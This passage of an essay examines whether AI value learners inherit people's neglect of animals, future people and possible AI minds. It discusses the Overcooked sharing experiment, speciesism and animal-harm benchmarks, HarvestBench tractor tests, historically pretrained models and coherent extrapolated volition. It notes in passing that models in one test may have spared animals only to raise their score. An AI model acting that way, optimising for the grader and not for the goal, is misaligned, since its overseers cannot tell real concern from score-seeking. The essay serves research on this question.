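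The proposal would help a learner understand mammals and might make fear in a pig easier to recognize. It doesn't give pigs moral standing, because its purpose is to learn *human* values faster. A starting point drawn from mammals would also be of little help in understanding hens, toads or salmon.

### Beings that leave no record

Future people have no behaviour to observe. Baum points out that nobody can survey or scan them either, so someone alive now would have to act as their proxy. If the proxy shares the usual neglect of the future, the learner will inherit it. The role may still help against inattention, since a person whose job is to speak for people in 2150 has to think about them, but it would do less if the proxy doesn't care about them. How future people are represented matters because they could vastly outnumber those alive now, as the Earth should stay habitable for something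 like a few billion years.

The machine's choices sometimes decide whether the beings they affect will exist. Baum's example is posthumans, people whom technology has altered almost beyond recognition. In one poll, most Americans opposed a range of such technological enhancements, so a machine that served only present people might prevent posthumans from existing. Whether that would wrong anyone is an open question in ethics, since there would be no posthumans to object.

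Conscious AI systems may not exist yet, and it isn't clear how we would tell if they did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen agreed that we should avoid committing a moral atrocity by failing to consider whether AI systems have interests. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret wants value learning to count conscious AI systems and animals directly, instead of extrapolating only from humans.

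Today's AI systems do produce behaviour, but their developers trained them on human writing and ratings. A chatbot that asks for rest may be reporting an interest or repeating what people write, and its words alone don't show which. Baum hopes that an AI's source code might reveal its values more precisely than any survey could. That hope was more plausible for systems made of written rules than for networks with billions of learned parameters, which researchers can so far interpret only in part.

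### Adding up across species

Even with a perfect estimate of each animal's preferences, a machine would still need a way to compare preferences between animals. An individual's choices don't determine the scale of its rewards. This is harmless when the machine serves one individual, but not when it adds up the rewards of several.

Suppose the nest box is worth 2 units to the hen, and the higher price of her eggs is a loss of 0.5 units to a shopper, on his own scale. With one hen per shopper, the nest box is worth providing if one of the hen's units counts for more than a quarter of one of the shopper's. We can't learn how the units compare from the hen's choices or the shopper's. The same problem arises between two people, but they can talk to each other, and most of us assume that other people's pains are roughly like our own.

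One convention would scale every individual's outcomes so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. That treats the whole range of a worm's life as equal to the whole range of a person's, which few people would accept. Another would give more weight to more sophisticated minds, but Baum notes that the same reasoning would give humans less weight than posthumans or superintelligent machines. He also notes that bacteria, if they had standing, would outweigh everyone else by sheer number, and so might an AI copied many times.

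The animals' interests also conflict, since a fox benefits from killing a hen. Ziesche notes that most animals' preferences concern themselves and their kin, so a learner cannot infer a rule for sharing from them. He hopes that advanced AI might one day reduce the suffering of wild animals, but warns that a machine told only to end suffering could do so by painlessly killing them all. He proposes giving weight to self-preservation to guard against this, but a learner cannot determine how much weight from any animal's behaviour either.

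## What experiments show about inherited values

The toad road is an invented example, so whether real learners pick up real people's neglect has to be tested. A learned value can come from the demonstrators, the annotators or, in chatbots, *pretraining*. In that stage, before anyone rates a reply, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The better an experiment can separate these sources, the more we can learn from it about inheritance.

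### Two groups in a kitchen

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Culturally-attuned AI*, the full version of the cooking-game study whose learned reward function carried over to six new kitchens. They recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They chose these groups because earlier research had led them to expect more altruism from the Latino group.

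Each participant played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which chefs cook onion soup against the clock. The kitchen has two halves, with onions close to the stove on the left and much further away on the right. The left chef can put an onion on a shared counter between the halves, which saves the right chef the walk but leaves the left chef less time to cook. Each soup earns ten points for the chef who delivers it.

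Participants played three one-minute rounds, first on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. They did not know the other chef was a computer program. When the program was on the right, it displayed an exclamation mark to request help each time it walked past the counter empty-handed. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

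Oliveira and colleagues then cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short stretches, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down. In 476 of them (16%), the onion went to the other chef. The researchers trained four IRL agents with the maximum-entropy method: one on the Latino players' stretches, one on the White players', one on the stretches that ended in sharing, and one on those that didn't. The reward function was a small neural network whose inputs described the state of the game, such as the player's distance from the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion.

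To compare the agents, they calculated a *sharing ratio*:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average learned reward per step while sharing an onion}}{\text{average learned reward per step while cooking with it}}$$

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent trained only on not sharing. (Even the last had a ratio above zero, because holding an onion earns some reward whatever the player does with it.)

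The four agents had the same network, inputs and game, and differed only in whose play they learned from, so differences in their learned rewards can be attributed to the demonstrators. It is less clear which difference between the demonstrators the agents picked up. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group, and men shared more than women, an effect the researchers estimated at twice the size of the cultural one. Latino participants still shared significantly more after adjustment for age, gender and politics, but the agents learned from unadjusted recordings. Some of the "Latino" agent's generosity may therefore come from the higher proportion of men in its data.

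The study also didn't measure what players noticed or believed, so the learner couldn't distinguish a player who missed the exclamation mark from one who saw it and carried on. In the second round, though, everyone played on the slow side and so found out how far the other chef had to walk. A random half received onions from the program, and the rest received none. In the third round, the players who had received help shared much more than they had in the first. The others barely changed, even though they had also learned of the other chef's difficulty, which suggests that ignorance of it was not the main reason people hadn't shared.

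The inferred reward function also depends on when the training data was collected. A learner trained on the third round of the players who had received help would infer a more generous reward function than one trained on the first round, though the rounds are only a few minutes apart.

### From onions to money

Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the six new kitchens, more steps in two and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White agent in all six.

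Oliveira and colleagues then moved from the cooking game to a task about donating money. One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. At every step, each loses 1 or 2 units to expenses, and from time to time each receives a salary, 5 to 15 units for the first agent and 2 for the other. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit. Its reward function has a weight of 1 on having any money itself and a penalty of 1 whenever its balance reaches zero. The weight on whether the other agent has any money comes from the cooking game.

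| Agent learned from | Weight on the other agent's having money |
|---|---|
| Stretches without sharing | 0 |
| White participants | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Stretches with sharing | 1 |

The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. The agent with a weight of 0 gains nothing from donating, no matter how much it has or how little the other has, so the zero carries over to the new task.

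This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the researchers connected the two tasks by hand. They decided that "the other chef has an onion" counts as "the other agent has the resource" and copied the number across. They acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias. If they had treated the onion as a competitor's equipment, the same numbers would have meant something different. They also did not check whether the Latino participants would donate more than the White ones in the second task, which they name as a test for future work. They cite research by Cronk, who found that Maasai men played a trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If people's generosity depends that much on framing, a weight from one game may be a poor guide to their behavior in another.

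The stakes were also low. Participants received a flat fee regardless of the number of soups, and the chef they declined to help was a program. Because nobody was harmed, the experiment shows that a learner can inherit a group's level of concern, but not that it can inherit a moral blind spot.

The researchers regard this inheritance as desirable. "We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems," Rajesh Rao, the senior author, said in a University of Washington news release, and his colleague Andrew Meltzoff compared the method to the way children absorb values from the adults around them. That is a reasonable aim where cultures differ and neither is wrong. In their article, the researchers concede that the same process could teach an AI the stereotypes and prejudices of its group, as it does with children. They suggest filtering what the agent learns and does, to block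 behaviour that is discriminatory or that breaks the society's laws and principles. This could work for prejudice that the society officially condemns but still practises, but it wouldn't catch a blind spot, since a society has no law or principle against something it hasn't noticed.

### Classifying remarks about animals

Attitudes toward animals are a better test of a blind spot, and most experiments on these attitudes use chatbots. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 remarks about using animals. A language model wrote the remarks and three people checked them. The remarks are casual and in the first person, such as praise for the durability of new buffalo-hide boots. More than half are about meat, and the rest include hunting, fur and leather.

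The researchers asked 17 models from six developers whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They labelled 49% of the remarks about fur as wrong, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. This roughly matches Western custom, in which fur is more controversial than meat.

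More capable models didn't consistently do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 30% of the remarks as wrong, while its successors Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 labelled 19% and 21%. The rate for Google's Gemini models fell by about six percentage points with each version. Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, had the highest rate at 53%, ahead of the newer Llama 4. All of these models have since been superseded, but the lack of consistent improvement still counts against the hope that capability alone would correct the neglect.

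Calling a higher score "better", however, assumes the benchmark's contested moral view. The benchmark treats 100% as the ideal score, so a model loses marks whenever it calls a leather jacket acceptable. Many thoughtful people would also call it acceptable, and they would see a model that scores 34% as moralizing about a third of the time. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether the models condemned more or less than the public would. The difference between fur and meat doesn't prove that the models copied custom either, because someone could argue that people need food more than they need fur coats.

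A second study by the same team did compare models with people, with mixed results. Seven models completed a questionnaire on attitudes to animals, scored from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more speciesist. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American adults had averaged about 3.6. The models were then given the dilemma of the two sinking boats, in which children had tended to save ten pigs over one person and adults hadn't. The models almost always saved one person over a hundred dogs or pigs, more consistently than adults had. But when the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities, every model was neutral, whereas people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

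These models were milder than people when asked about attitudes, harsher in one kind of forced choice, and more impartial in another. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. They also assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data, in which case a model could have learned which answers look enlightened.

In the third study, four models had to continue sentences that began with killing, processing or eating an animal. On average, they complied 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, and refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They also used euphemisms more often for the farmed animals (54% against 22%) and justified violence against them more often (19% against less than 1%). The comparison doesn't assume that eating animals is wrong. Under most moral theories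 based on the animal's own characteristics, a pig and a dog deserve similar consideration, but the models treated them differently, as Western societies do.

None of the three studies can show where the pattern came from, because testing a finished chatbot measures only the combined effect of its training. The researchers speculate that the pattern reflects both pretraining text that treats farming as normal and later training on human preferences.

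Related tests examine the advice that models give. AnimalHarmBench, presented by Kanepajs and colleagues in 2025, used questions from Reddit and invented ones to measure the risk that a model's answers would lead to harm to animals. The second version has 26 questions, such as what to consider when designing a protein bar made of crickets, and credits models for giving animals moral consideration without being asked. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* argues that the tests are worthwhile because other feedback is especially unlikely to correct neglect of animals. That seems right, since a user who receives a good recipe has no reason to complain about harm to crickets. The scoring again depends on a contested moral judgment, because many users would consider unrequested advice about insect welfare a fault. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article on a successor to these tests, warns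 that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals if asked, but that this may not carry over to the help it gives.

### What newer models pay to spare an animal

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested that gap in *HarvestBench*, using a setup similar to the toad road. Nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, each controlled tractors harvesting corn. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to harvest everything without killing any animals. Hitting a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor. All nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the controls and the fuel penalties.

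The models worked under one of two sets of instructions. One said the team's score depended on the harvest, teamwork and whether the models behaved as a moral agent, without defining "moral agent". The other left out morality, and neither listed the animals as a criterion. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions don't |
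|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

(Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17.8% of the animals with the moral instruction. Brazilek and colleagues left its other figure out because the model had run without its reasoning mode.)

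Adding a few words to the prompt made six of the eight models go from killing nearly every animal to sparing most or nearly all of them. Both versions of the prompt mentioned the pig in front of the tractor, so the models can't have been ignorant of it. The added words seem to have worked more like a reminder to an inattentive person. But they also made morality part of the score, so the models may have spared the animals to score points. Brazilek and colleagues say that the models' written reasoning is consistent with either explanation. Some models also described the task as a game in that reasoning, so they might behave differently with a real tractor.

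Removing four bullet points about how the tractor works from the instructions eliminated most of the concern, even though none of them mentioned animals. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Removing an irrelevant block of text of the same length did not cause a similar drop.

An observer could apply the noisy-choice rule to these models as if they were drivers. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when avoiding one took 1 unit of fuel, and 38.7% when it took 8. Fitting the rule to these two rates gives a weight of about 11 units of fuel per animal and a noise scale of about 6. The fitted rule predicts 19% when avoiding an animal takes 2 units, close to the 17.8% observed. But it also predicts that a model this noisy would hit about a fifth of the rocks, and Sonnet 5 hit almost none, so random error doesn't explain how it treated the animals. Each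 decision came from a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the others, and different copies seem to have reached different judgements about whether the animal counted. Without the moral instruction, the same procedure would yield a weight of roughly zero, so no single number is the weight that Sonnet 5 inherited.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and boars more often than pigs. In the sentence-completion study, by contrast, farmed animals fared worse, though the comparison group there included pets. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, the models treated pigs as assets in the farm scenario and as food in the sentence-completion study.

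*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) found a similar dependence on instructions when ten models acted as a booking agent choosing among trips, some of which exploited animals. With ordinary instructions, no model did better than the baseline. When the instructions described the company as an ethical brand, the share of choices that avoided exploitation rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. Of the four models that took both this test and the farm test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the farm test and best on this one.

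These designs hold the model fixed and change the instructions, so researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to the instructions. The results show that the concern the instructions bring out is present in many models, but not whether it came from pretraining text or from annotators. The neglect is those models' default when a task gives them another goal.

### Models trained only on old text

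Researchers can isolate the effect of pretraining text by restricting it. A model trained only on books written before some date should have moral blind spots similar to those of the period. Several groups have built such models, mainly to give historians and economists a model with no knowledge of later events.

The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models whose training text ends at different dates between 1913 and 1946, according to the summary in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth state in *History LLMs* that models of this kind reproduce the beliefs and normative judgements of their period more reliably than modern models told to play a role, but their article gives no measurements to support this. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained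 on books from 1880 to 1914 imitated the prose style of the time much better than a modern model did, though style is easier to inherit and to check than moral judgement.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe in the most detail how hard it is to keep later values out of a model. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. A newly pretrained model only continues text, so developers normally teach it to answer questions by showing it answers from people or modern chatbots, which would carry modern views. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage apart from small function words. In fifteen of the training dialogues, the answers are speeches from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, so the model learned to respond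 partly from Victorian members of parliament, all of them men.

Modern influence still reached the model. Claude Opus wrote some of the questions, and a language model helped select which question-and-answer pairs to keep. The library catalogue listed some journals that began before 1913 by their starting date, so later volumes passed the filter. The model also knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts, because someone has to elicit particular responses and judge them.

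Leakage of this kind makes the evidence lopsided. If a 1913 model defends the equality of women, the view may come from suffragists in its corpus or from a stray modern page. If it dismisses their equality, modern text is a less likely source, though a weak model might also just produce confused answers. (TypewriterLM correctly recalled at most about a fifth of the historical events before its cutoff on which the team tested it, even on the lenient measure.)

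Old text is a poor record of how people behaved. Buyers of slave-grown sugar left few books about buying it, while abolitionists wrote many. A model trained on a library therefore learns the arguments of the period's critics along with its habits. An IRL learner watching the period's shoppers would not learn those arguments. Library collections are also skewed. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, most of them American, and Göttlich and colleagues relay a warning that such models reproduce inequalities in whose writing survived and was digitized.

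A convincing test would train models on text up to successive dates, ask each the same moral questions, and compare the answers with what historians know from other sources about opinion at the time. The results would be evidence about values in published writing, but they wouldn't settle what a learner would infer from the same people's conduct. ProgressGym uses models of successive centuries to study moral change, but it belongs with proposals to idealize people's values.

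### Separating annotators from text

Annotators are the hardest source of a finished chatbot's values to isolate. In the driving study in which raters rewarded heroic behaviour, researchers could trace a trained agent's self-sacrifice to the ratings because they had access to the ratings, the reward model and the agent. Researchers testing a commercial chatbot usually have access only to the chatbot.

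Comparing a model before and after it is trained to answer questions would help separate the attitudes it absorbed from text from the effects of that training. Luo and colleagues report large differences in factual recall from such comparisons. Talkie-1930, a model trained on text up to 1930, correctly recalled 2.9% of pre-cutoff events before this training and 34.5% after it. If the training can change so much about which facts a model produces, it could also bring out or suppress attitudes the model absorbed from text, so a finished chatbot's moral answers shouldn't be treated as a sample of its pretraining data.

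An auditor with access to the ratings could look for neglect directly. Suppose she collects 400 pairs of replies that match in accuracy, clarity and tone, but one reply in each pair leads to less harm to animals. If annotators prefer the less harmful reply in half of the pairs, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points either way. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, so the weight annotators give to the harm lies somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means indifference. She could then score the same pairs with the reward model. If it gives the less harmful replies much higher scores, that preference didn't come from these annotators' choices, and a likely source is the language model that the reward model was built from. If it scores both replies about equally, it has inherited the annotators' indifference, or at least has learned nothing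 to offset it.

Annotators' choices may not reflect their own values. A company's written guidelines may tell them to prefer short, helpful answers that don't lecture, and an annotator who follows the guidelines will mark down a reply that brings up chicken welfare, whatever her own view. An auditor would need to compare ratings made with and without the guidelines to tell the company's values from the annotators'. Averaging the ratings would also hide a minority of annotators who did care about chickens, which is one reason to record annotators' disagreements.

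The auditor would also have to think of testing for harm to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that AI practitioners share the public's bias about animals, and that this leaves gaps in the checks they design. The 400 pairs can reveal indifference only to the harm that the auditor chose to vary, so they would miss a harm that neither she nor the annotators have noticed.

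## Correcting neglect by idealizing people's values

If a learner inherits neglect by recording what people value now, one remedy is *idealization*, which has it infer what they would value if they were better informed, more reflective or more consistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring her that, because you think she would ask for it if she knew what was there.

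A planner that accounts for people's ignorance already corrects for a single missing fact in this way. Idealization can go much further and may produce values that nobody holds yet.

### Four operations

Idealizing a person's values combines several operations, which act on different kinds of neglect. It gives her facts she lacks, gives her more time and arguments for reflection, makes her beliefs and wishes consistent, and gives weight to her wishes to have better desires, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes.

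| Operation | Ignorance | Inattention | Avoidance | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add facts | Corrects it | No effect | Supplies the fact she avoided | No effect |
| Add reflection | No effect without the fact | Corrects it | Corrects it if she doesn't look away again | Corrects it only if an argument starts from something she cares about |
| Remove inconsistency | No effect | No effect | Brings it into the open | Corrects it or entrenches it |
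| Grant the wish to be better | No effect without the fact | Corrects it if she wishes she noticed | Corrects it if she wishes she had looked | Corrects it if she wishes she cared |

On the toad road, drivers who care but have never heard of the toads only need to be told about them, and drivers who care but rarely notice them only need to stop and think.

Removing inconsistency is less reliable. Suppose a driver believes that suffering is bad no matter who suffers, knows that toads suffer, and doesn't care about them. She can become consistent by caring about toads or by narrowing her principle to human suffering, and consistency alone doesn't favour either change. One can read Aristotle's defence of natural slavery as a change of the second kind.

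Idealization can correct more neglect if it also counts people's wish to be better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that, in the sense that matters, Fred doesn't want to kill Steve. Similarly, if a driver doesn't care about toads but wishes she were kinder to animals, the learner could use that wish to correct for her neglect.

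Idealizing a driver's values will not change them if she knows the facts, has thought about them, holds no principle that covers toads and doesn't want to be different.

Idealization can also remove concern that people have now. A villager who spares toads because she thinks killing one brings bad luck would lose her reason to spare them once she learned the truth, and might then take the short road.

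### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's paper contains the best-known proposal for idealizing everyone's values at once. He proposes that a machine far more intelligent than people should do what humankind would want if everyone knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. He calls this humankind's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). He assumes that the machine's builders already know how to give it any goal they choose.

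A person's volition can differ from their decision. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he wanted the diamond.

To find everyone's volition, the machine models people's minds and changes the models, not the people. It adds knowledge to a model, lets it think for a year, or simulates fifty years of it growing up alongside models of other people. It then measures how reliable the result is.

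- *Spread* is unpredictability. If a driver's view of toads after fifty years depends on which of two books she happens to read first, her volition on toads has a wide spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, a person wouldn't want a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

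Avoidance can make a person's wishes contradict each other, which Yudkowsky calls muddle. In his example, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Some buyers of factory-farmed meat may be like Fred, in that they don't want to hear how the animals live but would be horrified if they found out.

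The machine next combines the volitions of everyone alive, taking into account how strong and how settled each one is. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The machine acts only where volitions *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree.

The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky supposes that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance and spread therefore weaken the case for bringing something about much faster than the case for preventing it. If the volitions turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate,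 the machine should shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's values far enough to find common practices that seem as normal now as slavery once did, but that our later selves will regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-produced tools. The greater weight on "no" would help beings that people actively harm, because a minority of idealized people could stop a practice without everyone else's support. It would do less for beings that people merely fail to help, such as wild animals dying of disease, because helping them requires a "yes", which needs wider agreement.

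Shortly after writing these rules, Yudkowsky added a passage in which he reclassified the ones about coherence and influence as optional. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace his first version with something better, and said that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure.

### Why it starts from humankind alone

The machine extrapolates the values only of humans who are alive when it starts. If they would want chimpanzees to have a say, Yudkowsky expects them to add chimpanzees when they revise the procedure. To explain why he won't make that choice for them, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and sincerely feared making a mistake. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could advise them to extrapolate everybody's. They would give him the same advice, so he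 should follow it.

Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people turn out to be kind when their values are extrapolated. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write in a bill of rights, which he regards as a way of taking over the world. He allows only an off switch, perhaps controlled by one person, a "Last Judge", who looks at the outcome and says yes or no.

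A Last Judge has blind spots too. Yudkowsky observes that Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Arbital's page describes imaginary ancient Greeks who build such a machine and are appalled that its plans include no glorious deaths in battle. A judge who rejects whatever horrifies him may reject a catastrophe or the correction of his own neglect, and the two could feel much the same to him at the time.

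The editors of Arbital also ask why the machine shouldn't extrapolate all mammals, and give three answers.

1. Mammals might not matter. If they do, idealized humans will find this out and include them, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent.
2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals that suffer.
3. People disagree about animals, and a procedure that favours one side invites a fight over who controls the machine. Those who care can instead spend their share of influence on protecting animals.

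They add that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such a machine, so a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it.

In the first answer, the editors treat the verdict of idealized humans as the standard of what is right. They say that if our extrapolated volitions don't decide to care about mammals, then caring about them "wasn't right". A moral realist would reply that idealized humans could be wrong about pigs, just as idealized slave owners could be wrong about slaves. The third answer is about power, and here the editors note that animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw support or get angry at being left out. That explains why builders may need to satisfy humans, but it has no bearing on whether pigs matter.

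Moret objects that CEV makes every nonhuman being depend on the goodwill of idealized humans. He compares it with a procedure that extrapolates only men's values. Men might, after enough reflection, want to give women's interests equal weight, but nobody would accept a procedure that relied on this. Moret argues that the risk is greater for animals because humans feel less for beings unlike themselves, and because how people treat farmed animals is evidence about human psychology. In a possible world where men had treated women as people treat chickens, we would trust the men-only procedure even less. He doesn't think we need to be sure that a being matters to include it, since even some chance of harming it is a reason for care.

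Moret proposes instead to extrapolate the values of every being that might be sentient, adding future beings when they come into existence. If the machine served whatever beings would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds that are very easy to please, and please them at everyone else's expense. Under Moret's proposal, only beings already included can decide which new ones to create.

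It is hard to know what a squirrel would want if it knew more and had reflected on its values. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the machine would supply the missing abilities in both cases. This reply may underrate the difference between the two, because humans have opinions about how they would like to grow and squirrels probably don't. But the animal interests that matter most here hardly need extrapolation, since a salmon already wants not to suffocate.

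### Caligula and the contented majority

Idealizing people's values would fully correct their neglect if every informed, clear-thinking person ended up caring about others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a counterexample, an *ideally coherent Caligula*, named after the reputedly cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula's only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error and has no conflicting wishes.

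A person with Caligula's values could be fully coherent. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, accepts that such a Caligula has reason to torture people. She stresses that he would be very unlike a human being and that everyone else would still have every reason to stop him. A moral realist would say that Caligula is making a terrible mistake, although no argument from his own values would show him that.

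Real people with cruel wishes usually also want love, respect or a clear conscience, and reflecting on those wants could lead them to give up the cruel ones. So the Caligula example shows that idealization isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often it would fail. The more important case for neglect is a much more ordinary one, an informed and consistent person who doesn't care about toads.

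In the village of 1,000 people, the route planner avoids the toad road once 67 of them care enough. If only 20 care now, idealizing everyone's values still saves the toads as long as 47 of the other 980, fewer than one in twenty, would have cared had they known or noticed. If the others are indifferent even after reflection, the planner counts their saved minutes and the toads die. A Caligula who values the toads' deaths as much as a carer values their lives matters far less than this indifferent majority, because he raises the threshold only from 67 to 68.

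This depends on adding up preferences. Some bargaining rules give a cruel minority far more power. In a note of 2023 on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw in a rule under which, if negotiations fail, one randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others can then expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

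from a breakdown, which is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for not causing one.

To deal with a selfish majority, the editors suggest that the machine could extrapolate its builders' volitions separately and give them a single yes-or-no vote on the result it extrapolates from humanity. If they reject it, the machine tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. This vote could protect animals only if the idealized builders care about them enough to reject a result that most of humanity endorses.

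### What an ideal adviser would know

Philosophers discussed idealization long before anyone proposed it for machines. *Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Critics have questioned whether anyone could be fully informed, and why a fully informed person's wishes should bind the rest of us.

David Sobel objects that comparing lives properly seems to require knowing what it is like to live them, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A woman who has always lived in a closed religious community experiences it differently from a visitor who remembers city life, so an adviser who has lived both lives can't know hers as she does. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives and restoring it all at the end might leave the adviser too disturbed to give advice.

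The form of the information can decide whether idealization corrects neglect. A driver unmoved by reading that two toads die on every trip may be moved by a film of one dying. An idealization that included the experience of a farmed salmon might change far more minds than one that included only figures. But a human mind may be unable to contain a salmon's experience, and a designer who chooses films over figures has already influenced the result. To be even-handed, the designer would also have to show what the lost minutes mean to a driver with a sick child at home.

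Sobel also worries that a vastly superior adviser might look at our limited lives as we look at severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. A reader's comment on Arbital's page suggests a possible reply. The adviser could be given only knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time, so that it sees that person as misinformed rather than hopeless.

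Connie Rosati objects that to appreciate every possible life, a person would need traits and sensibilities she now lacks, and might become someone else. It is unclear why that other person's preferences should settle what is good for her. One answer is to change her in small steps, each of which she would endorse before the next. CEV does something similar. It counts only the parts of a person that she would want counted, and gives her volition less influence the further it is from her present self. But small steps also limit how much neglect the process can correct, since a slave owner who had to approve every step might never approve the one that would lead him to support abolition.

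David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize. We prefer to judge colours in daylight and to make decisions when sober, and the obvious explanation is that good conditions help us see what is there. A moral realist can give this explanation because she thinks value exists independently of our attitudes, but someone who holds that idealized attitudes *make* things valuable can't, and seems to idealize only to avoid awkward conclusions.

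Fred's diamond suggests a partial reply. Fred wanted a diamond before he knew where it was, so the missing fact serves an aim he already had, and the reply doesn't depend on any independent truth about values. This works for a driver who cares about toads but doesn't know they are there, but not for one who doesn't care, since the extra reflection has no existing aim to serve. Enoch's question is therefore hardest to answer for indifference, the kind of neglect that most needs some further standard.

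### Which idealization?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises related doubts about the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. He finds the view attractive for small improvements, such as being calmer or knowing more. For larger ones, he imagines a vastly enhanced future self whom he no longer understands. If he had to choose between creating that self's favourite world and creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, he could at least understand the appeal of the puppies.

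One of his doubts is that idealized values may be indeterminate. Suppose a driver would give a toad a weight of 3 if she watched the film before studying the traffic figures, but 0 if she did them in the opposite order. She would be informed and consistent either way. Unless something favours one order, there is no fact about what she would value if idealized.

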